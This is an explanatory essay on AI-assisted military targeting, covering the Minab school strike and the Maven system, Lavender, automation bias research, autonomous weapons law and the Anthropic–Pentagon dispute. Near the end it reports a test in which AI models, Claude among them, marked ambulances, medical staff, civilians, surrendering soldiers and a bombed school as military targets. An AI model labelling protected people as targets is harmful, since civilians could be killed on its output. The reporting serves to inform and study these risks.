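| Using software to compare old and new images | Reviewers request this if they notice something odd; it is unclear whether anyone did |
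| Reviewing the danger to civilians | Nobody did |

The Pentagon had expanded its staff for civilian-harm reviews after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then cut the review teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten members to one. Planners chose not to involve the remaining staff in the Iran operation. Officials could not tell Bloomberg whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

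### What the software contributed

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It merges more than 150 sources of data into one display, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. Language models within it, such as Claude, summarise documents. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

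The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. People disagree about whether that makes the software a cause of the deaths. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame, because analysts had missed the changes or failed to enter them in the database. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. In September, officials who had worked on the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI.

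The two accounts are compatible, because one explains how the error arose and the other why nobody caught it. People left the wrong label in the database, probably before Maven was involved. But an old label does harm only if every later check misses it, and the speed of the operation made that more likely. The evidence for over-reliance comes from people closer to the investigation, though they spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not published their findings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that no reporting shows software deciding by itself to attack the school. Cooper has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

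Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why they did. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for spotting defects in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. The staff therefore took the lack of a warning from Maven about the school as a sign that the record had been checked, although it had not.

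Albergotti argues that an automated comparison of satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have exposed the mistake, so the case doesn't show that less software would have saved the school. The army was already using software to propose targets when Palantir, after the mistake, added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some.

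### Fourteen minutes for each target

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Nobody has published the number of teams that reviewed them. If ten teams had worked without a break during those 24 hours, each on different targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. Planners did not review every target on the day of its strike, and some sites had been on lists for years. If the same ten teams had spread their work over the preceding 48 hours, they would have had about 29 minutes for each target. Giving each target four hours of one team's time in that period would have taken 84 teams.

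Fourteen minutes is enough for an internet search, and Reuters found the school even in a list of Iranian businesses. It is also enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old one, if both are available. Time pressure therefore does not fully explain the failure. A reviewer can spend 14 minutes checking that the coordinates match the file and that the weapon suits the building, and never ask whether the building is still what the file describes.

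Extra reviewers do not help much if they all consult the same record. Suppose ten of the thousand proposed targets are mistakes, and a reviewer rejects nine out of every ten mistakes that the available information could reveal. If it could reveal all ten, one gets through on average. But if five come from outdated entries in a database that the reviewer also relies on, those five get through, along with an average of 0.5 of the others. A second reviewer using the same database reduces the average total only from 5.5 to 5.05. One person who looks at a recent photograph could catch more of the mistakes than both reviewers.

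### Who has answered for Minab

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. President Trump first blamed Iran, and as late as July said nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In July, Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of CNN's reporting, described the final phase as months overdue. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the report had been nearly complete for several months.

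In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December the Pentagon had not published it or announced any discipline or prosecution. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress include provisions to force its release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to hand it to a committee, which gives the Pentagon a reason not to call it complete. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cites the strike and the dismantling of civilian protection.

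The UN investigators went furthest, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime because the United States went ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Their findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

A finding against a country also does not establish which individuals are guilty. Human Rights Watch explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but that a violation is a war crime only if an individual acted deliberately or recklessly. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, argues that calling the Minab school strike a mistake does not excuse it, because a mistake can result from failing to take precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) asks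 whether a mistake would clear the commanders of criminal responsibility.

The answer depends on who knew what, and at Minab the knowledge and the authority seem to have belonged to different people. The analyst who noticed changes to the site in 2019 did not choose targets in 2026, and nothing public suggests that the people who approved the strike had read the analyst's remarks. Each approver may therefore have an honest excuse, as in the problem of many hands. The excuse is weaker for those who set the pace of the operation and removed the people whose job was to think about civilians. Even though they could not have foreseen the strike on this particular school, they could have foreseen that hurrying a thousand strikes with fewer checks would put some civilian building at risk. On Kiener's account of answerability, that is enough to oblige them to explain themselves.

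Earlier cases suggest that nothing more than such an explanation may follow. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. It disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. So far the Minab case lacks even a moral crumple zone, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any individual.

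### Lavender

The Minab strike began with a database's wrong description of a building, while in Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software selected the people to be listed as targets. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, draws on interviews with six officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said a program called Lavender scored each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people. That number depended on the minimum score, which the officers chose, as the engineer did for the mower's fawn detector.

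According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found that roughly 90 per cent were correct, and gave general approval to use the lists. The people wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. For junior militants, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no female members. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

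At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If one in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking each person's sex would have removed only the women. The officers also said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and often attacked such men at home. Senior officers made these moral decisions before any reviewer saw a name.

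The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

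Both accounts could be partly true, since tired officers with a long queue may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require. The main dispute is about what reviewers did with the output, and a label such as "database" does not resolve it. The six officers' anonymous accounts are not conclusive, though they described their own work in detail and in ways that reflected badly on themselves. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

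### Why people accept a machine's bad advice

The usual explanation for approvals of this kind is automation bias, which psychologists divide into two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite having reason not to. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a simulated flying task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). People with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored the instruments worse than people with no aid. Lavender, as the officers described it, made errors of commission more likely. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence made an error of omission, which is harder to notice because there is no advice to question.

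Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the first kind in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a series of photographs for less than a second each, with a symbol marking every target as an enemy or an ally. They then saw one photograph again without its symbol and said whether the target was an enemy or an ally. After hearing a robot's opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

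The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds roughly two-thirds of the time overall. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final ones about 50 per cent, no better than chance. When the robot agreed, they became more confident. A more human-looking robot had only slightly more influence, and it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

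Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time should defer to an adviser who is right more often, and participants never learned whether their own answers were correct. But the researchers had warned them that the robot's abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong, so they had little reason to trust it over what they saw themselves. The experiment is less informative about trained officers with a file in front of them, because it deliberately made participants uncertain by showing them the pictures so briefly. Some of the time pressure in a fast campaign has a similar effect.

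In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

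These participants were members of the public, and a survey task has none of the consequences of a strike. But if the pattern holds in armies, a short introductory course could make approvers worse at their job by replacing wariness with a little confidence. This matters when software spreads quickly through an organisation, as Maven did at the Pentagon within a year. Staff would need to learn the faults of the particular system they use, including what it does not check.

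In a newer experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI system that tended to favour attacking, and with one that tended to favour restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the system's tendency shifted their decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either system.

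The experiment shows that automation bias could be useful, because a cautious system could restrain a hasty officer. It also means that whoever tunes the system takes part in the decision to kill, while the person who approves the target feels less responsible for that decision. As with the drivers in George and colleagues' simulator, how responsible a person feels is poor evidence of who is responsible, and an army cannot rely on that feeling to keep its officers careful.

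### What makes an approval a person's own

The tracking condition of meaningful human control suggests testing whether an approval could have responded to a good reason to refuse. At Minab, the presence of a school was a decisive reason to refuse. An American analyst had recorded changes to the site that might have revealed the school, but apparently neither the analyst's remarks nor the school's presence was known to the people who approved the strike. They would surely have refused if they had known, so their values were not at fault. Their approval was formally a decision, but without that information it could not have come out differently.

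To learn of a reason to reject a target, an approver needs at least one source of information besides the proposal, such as a recent image or a colleague who knows the area. The approver also needs to know which checks the software has made and which it has not. If the screen had shown the date of the newest image and the date when someone last confirmed the building's use, the staff at Central Command would have had important information, and the absence of a warning would have been less reassuring.

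An officer who knows a reason to refuse a target also needs a real chance to act on it. An officer with 20 seconds per name can refuse only the targets that look wrong immediately. One whose superiors ask for more targets each day will find it hard to refuse even with an hour to think. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and when the file is incomplete the default should be not to strike. Auto GCAS, which steers fighter jets away from the ground, similarly does nothing when its data is doubtful. In targeting, the officer is the one who must hold back, and a missed target is usually easier to put right than a bombed school.

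Commanders can reply that the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could retaliate, and that a slower campaign might have led to the deaths of soldiers and of civilians in the countries that Iran attacked. That argument is strong for a missile launcher that will drive away within minutes, but much weaker for a building that had stood for a decade, which planners could have checked weeks before the war or struck on the third day. Sorting targets by how long they will stay in place would leave reviewers most of their time for the cases that need it.

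Another reply is that no commander can personally consider a thousand targets in a day the way the minister in the Gerry Adams case had to consider each detention. The commander can honestly approve only the process: the rules for listing a site, the number of reviewers and the error rate the army will accept. The commander should answer for that decision, but it is different from judging one building, and it would be misleading to say that the commander approved each strike.

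An army could measure how well its reviewers catch mistaken targets. Airport security services test their staff by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens and recording who spots them. An army could similarly put known schools and clinics, labelled as barracks, into its training queues and record how often reviewers reject them at the pace of a real campaign. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army has published such a rejection rate, or the proportion of all proposed targets that its reviewers reject.

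## Weapons that select their own targets

A person launches an autonomous weapon, but the weapon selects what or whom to hit, and no one reviews that choice before it attacks. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists reported it, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

### From launch to strike

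An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar station, and attacks when the match is close enough. Its operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot chooses every target. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that the term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning and that people often confuse these weapons with ones that a person supervises.

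Firm evidence about the use of weapons that select their own targets in current wars is scarce, because outsiders seldom see the software that distinguishes them. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two reported cases from 2026. In June a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten drones had lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainians who examined it found cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously.

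The first account comes from someone who builds drones, and the second from the side under attack. If the Russian drone really had no antenna, nobody could have called it back. But its software may not have chosen the victims, since someone could have programmed it to fly to a fixed point and use the cameras only for navigation.

### What the commander still decides

Before launch, a commander can still choose where the weapon searches, for how long, and what type of target it may attack. If the communications link works, someone may also be able to call off an attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) treats the power to stop an attack as a kind of control separate from the one designers build in. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders set out their instructions in "advance control directives", partly so that someone is clearly responsible for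 what follows.

These choices can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone hunts military lorries and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a target. If it searches a square 10 kilometres on each side that contains 300 civilian vehicles, it will wrongly select 0.6 of them on average. If the commander shrinks the square to 2 kilometres on each side and the traffic is evenly spread, the same drone will encounter only 12 civilian vehicles, and the average falls to 0.024, or about one mistake in 42 launches. A longer search raises the danger again because more vehicles drive into the square.

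The power to call off an attack is the least dependable of these controls. It needs a radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because enemies jam radio links. According to Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drones began choosing targets once they had lost their link and nobody could stop them. Their designers had decided what they would do without a link, and could have made them turn back or come down harmlessly instead.

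### Whether it wrongs the victim

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argued in 2012 that these weapons would wrong the people they killed even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a person has weighed the reasons for it, much as a defendant is entitled to a human judge as well as a correct verdict. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, told its Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. He argued that a machine cannot grasp what a life is worth, so it treats the person it kills as a mere target.

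*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) distinguishes the objection that no one considers whether to spare the victim from the fear that machines will make mistakes. The first objection also differs from Sparrow's objection that there is no one to hold responsible, because it would apply even if an officer accepted all the blame. The International Committee of the Red Cross raises ethical objections of this kind as well as legal and humanitarian ones. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects are unpredictable, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

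One reply is that the dignity argument condemns too much. An artillery crew never sees the people it kills, and according to the Israeli officers who described Lavender, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. A defender can answer that the artillery officer at least decided to hit a particular place at a particular time. But then the objection depends on how much the commander leaves the weapon to decide. A drone that attacks one trench for five minutes is hardly different from a shell, but one that hunts individuals across a district all day is.

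A second reply appeals to the interests of the people at risk. A woman who lives near a battlefield has good reason to prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill her, and it would be hard to persuade her that the more dangerous one respects her dignity. The dignity argument is weak in her case, because a soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake has not weighed the value of her life either. It is stronger for soldiers, whom the weapon kills on purpose and whom a human enemy sometimes spares. The Red Cross's proposed ban roughly follows this distinction, though it would still allow some weapons that target tanks, which have people in them.

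### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers, who sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear or anger. Soldiers who kill civilians often say they acted in self-defence. Arkin says a robot would not need that excuse because it can be designed to put civilians' lives above its own survival. Robots also don't tire. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment, but it opens with a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Arkin's publisher, Routledge, says only that "the first steps" towards robots that outperform soldiers ethically are "within reach in the future".

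In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the equipment that carries it out. It operates only after a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and then works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is a group of soldiers" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The system must be certain enough of what it has seen, and people set the required level of certainty for each mission.
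2. It loads the rules. The laws of war stay in permanent memory, and two people must agree to change them. The orders for the particular mission are in temporary memory.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it and reports which one.
4. It checks whether any order requires an attack. If none does, the weapon holds fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm to others. If every combination does too much harm, the weapon holds fire.

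The limit for "too much" in the last step comes from a table that people filled in beforehand. The table grades a target's military importance from 1 to 5 and permits no harm to bystanders or their property at grade 1, low harm at grade 2, medium harm at grades 3 and 4, and high harm at grade 5. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on the protected list. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the convoy was a grade 2 target and the program classed the expected harm as low.

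Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design. The design's best feature is that it holds fire unless it finds both permission and an order to attack. If a target surrenders or is wounded, the governor also reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and calls for troops to take a prisoner, a rule that Sparrow's imaginary aircraft lacked.

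### Sharkey's objection

Every later step relies on the first being right. If the system has labelled an ambulance as an army lorry, the attack can pass all the remaining checks. Arkin's team acknowledged that their work assumed machines would learn to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argues that the law of war defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer nothing definite to detect. A farmer carrying a rifle may be guarding his sheep, and a fighter may wear a farmer's clothes. Telling them apart often depends on knowing what they intend to do. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) summarises Asaro and Sharkey's argument that autonomous weapons cannot follow the reasoning about necessity, discrimination and proportionality that the law requires, or adapt when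 the morally important facts change.

A test by the American firm Vals AI in November 2026 gives Sharkey some support. Its researchers showed leading AI models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes round military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several companies' models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Opus 5.5 also marked the bombed school in Minab as a target in 69 per cent of its responses to satellite photographs. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

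These are general-purpose models, and an army would presumably use software it had trained for the task. OpenAI's three models never marked the school, so such software can avoid that error. Sharkey's objection about recognition concerns present machines and might not apply to better ones. Homeland Security Newswire points out that an army can test a fixed program before a battle, but a weapon that keeps learning in use may no longer behave as it did in the tests, and an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data.

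Better cameras would not settle the question of proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no sensor measures military advantage or whether harm is excessive. Arkin's governor avoids this problem by looking up an answer that people entered beforehand. So whoever graded the convoy and filled in the table, not the software, judged whether the people in the taxi may die, and did so without knowing there would be a taxi.

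Human commanders also set limits on civilian deaths in advance. The Israeli army, according to its officers, fixed how many it would accept for each junior militant. A judgment made before launch may be good enough for a convoy in open country, but it is less likely to be in a town, where the importance of a target and the number of bystanders can both change within minutes.

### "Control" and "judgment"

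Many campaigners and governments want rules that guarantee "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) traces this demand to the fear of weapons that roam over a wide area for long periods with no human supervisor available. It defines meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. This definition is narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which in principle allows a weapon to be under control while nobody is watching it.

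The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, which sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to a summary by the Department of War, as the department now calls itself, the main requirements are that designers must let commanders and operators exercise that judgment, the weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use it must take care and obey the law of war.

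American officials consider the term "control" misleading and too restrictive. Their delegation in Geneva argued that an operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he just presses a button by reflex to approve its suggestions. That is a good point, and it fits the officers' account of Lavender's reviewers. But *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* notes that the directive never specifies what level of judgment is "appropriate".

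| Case | "Control", meaning an operator who can intervene | "Appropriate judgment" |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each strike in 20 seconds | Met in form | Doubtful, by the American delegation's own reasoning |
| A drone hunts tanks in an empty desert for 20 minutes while an operator watches | Met | Met |
| The same drone loses its link and carries on | Not met | Met, if the commander weighed that risk beforehand |
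| A drone with no link hunts individual soldiers in a city all day | Not met | Depends on the meaning of "appropriate" |

The two sides have moved closer. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds wide agreement on the need for something like "context-appropriate human judgment", and growing agreement that people can exercise it before they deploy a weapon. This could allow weapons that select their own targets. The compromise works best where little can change after launch, because a judgment made beforehand cannot account for soldiers who surrender after the drone has left.

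American policy may soon become looser. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The order called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter published by his office against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS wants a broader definition that treats targeting software as a weapon in its own right, which could extend the rules for autonomous weapons to systems like Maven.

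Engineers also may not do what a directive requires. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects surveyed were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

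### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". This brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans.

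Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over his department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a military cannot operate with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

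The government and Anthropic each have a claim to moral authority. Voters can remove a government that wages war badly, but they cannot remove Amodei. The maker, though, knows most about the product's faults. In Matthias's account of responsibility, a user who ignores the operating manual becomes responsible for the result, and a warning that Claude is unfit for a task works the same way. Anthropic can give such a warning without having a veto over how Claude is used. Its terms went further and forbade the use, but the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

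Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. It refused, and that day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that the first law did not apply to a company that was not trying to sabotage anything. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers anyone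 who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority took this to include a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that,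 according to the Pentagon's technology chief in September, 90 per cent of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic.

Neither court decided whether AI should direct weapons, and two other facts complicate both sides' positions. OpenAI said in July that its own Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI much like the one it had refused from Anthropic. In the Vals AI test, Anthropic's models were among the readiest to mark targets when simply asked. The versions the government used may behave differently, but Anthropic's training had evidently done little to build the company's own rule into the models it sells to the public.

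### What states agreed in Geneva

A contract for "any lawful use" makes the law of war the main limit on a weapon. That law already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols include restrictions on mines and a ban on blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

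Before the treaty's members met for a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on the possible elements of an agreement, but not on whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Most countries at the conference favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

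The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the text gives the experts two years to "develop" an international instrument. They must also recommend what legal force it should have. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, called the mandate "watered-down".

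States still have to decide which weapons to ban, which only to regulate, and whether the rules will be binding. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would address much of the dignity argument and avoid some of the hardest judgments about who is a civilian. It would also forbid the autonomous attacks that Ukrainian drones reportedly made on Russian soldiers, and a country under invasion may be unwilling to give those up.

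Limits on area and time would reduce mistakes more directly, as the example of the lorries suggests, but they would be harder to enforce. Investigators can check a wrecked drone for an antenna, but they would need the army's launch records to learn how large an area its commander told it to search. Armies do not readily hand over such evidence, as the Pentagon's delay over Minab suggests.

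## Care robots that follow written rules

The moral choices in a care home are smaller than those in war, but they arise all day: whether to wake someone for breakfast, how firmly to suggest a shower, what to tell a daughter on the phone. Developers hope that robots controlled by general AI models, like those behind chatbots, will help with this work. Such a robot could carry out spoken orders that its makers didn't foresee, so they cannot write a rule for each possible action. Instead, they write general rules in ordinary language and rely on a model to apply them.

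### A resident refuses her tablet

Suppose Ruth, who is 84, takes a blood pressure tablet every evening. At eight o'clock a nurse tells the home's robot to bring it to her, then goes to help someone who has fallen two floors below. Ruth tells the robot, "Not tonight." The tablets have been making her dizzy, but she doesn't mention that. The robot has at least six options:

1. Leave the tablet on the bedside table.
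2. Ask her why, and pass the answer to the nurse.
3. Tell her what a missed dose could do, and offer the tablet again.
4. Come back every ten minutes until she gives in.
5. Take the tablet away, record the refusal and alert the nurse.
6. Crush the tablet into her yoghurt.

Hiding the tablet in food would override Ruth's decision about her own body, and returning until she gives in would wear her down. A confused neighbour might swallow a tablet left by the bed. The other three options are defensible, and experienced nurses might disagree about how hard to try to persuade her. Asking Ruth why she refuses is the most likely to reveal her dizziness, which may be a good reason to change the prescription.

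Five parties have wishes about that tablet, and each wish reaches the robot by a different route.

| Whose wish | What they want | How it reaches the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A robot that harms nobody and brings no lawsuits | Training and general rules, months earlier |
| Care home | A record of every dose | Rules it adds for its own building |
| Daughter | No missed doses | Only if staff put her request in the care plan |
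| Nurse | The dose taken, or a quick warning that it wasn't | The evening's order |
| Ruth | To skip it tonight | Her words at the bedside |

Ruth expresses her wish last, and how much it counts depends on rules that other people wrote. If the maker trained the robot mainly to finish tasks, it treats her refusal as an obstacle, but if the rules require her consent, it stops the delivery when she refuses.

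There is at least time to involve a person. A blood pressure tablet can usually wait an hour, so the robot can keep it until the nurse is free. Some medicines, such as those for Parkinson's disease, work badly if given late, so for those the home would need someone who can reach the bedside quickly.

### What these robots can do in late 2026

Ruth's robot is still hypothetical. The closest thing to it may be Google DeepMind's latest system, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. One model plans, and another turns the plan into movement. Together they can make a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The system can also tie knots and do tasks that last several minutes. It may be close to being able to carry a tablet to a bedside. But the planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini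 Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using it for safety-critical work, including healthcare.

General-purpose models can now control robot arms too, without special training for the task. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes these robots as slow, expensive to run and clumsy at delicate work. The Next Web wrote in July that such machines were "still far from ready for the home" (*Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

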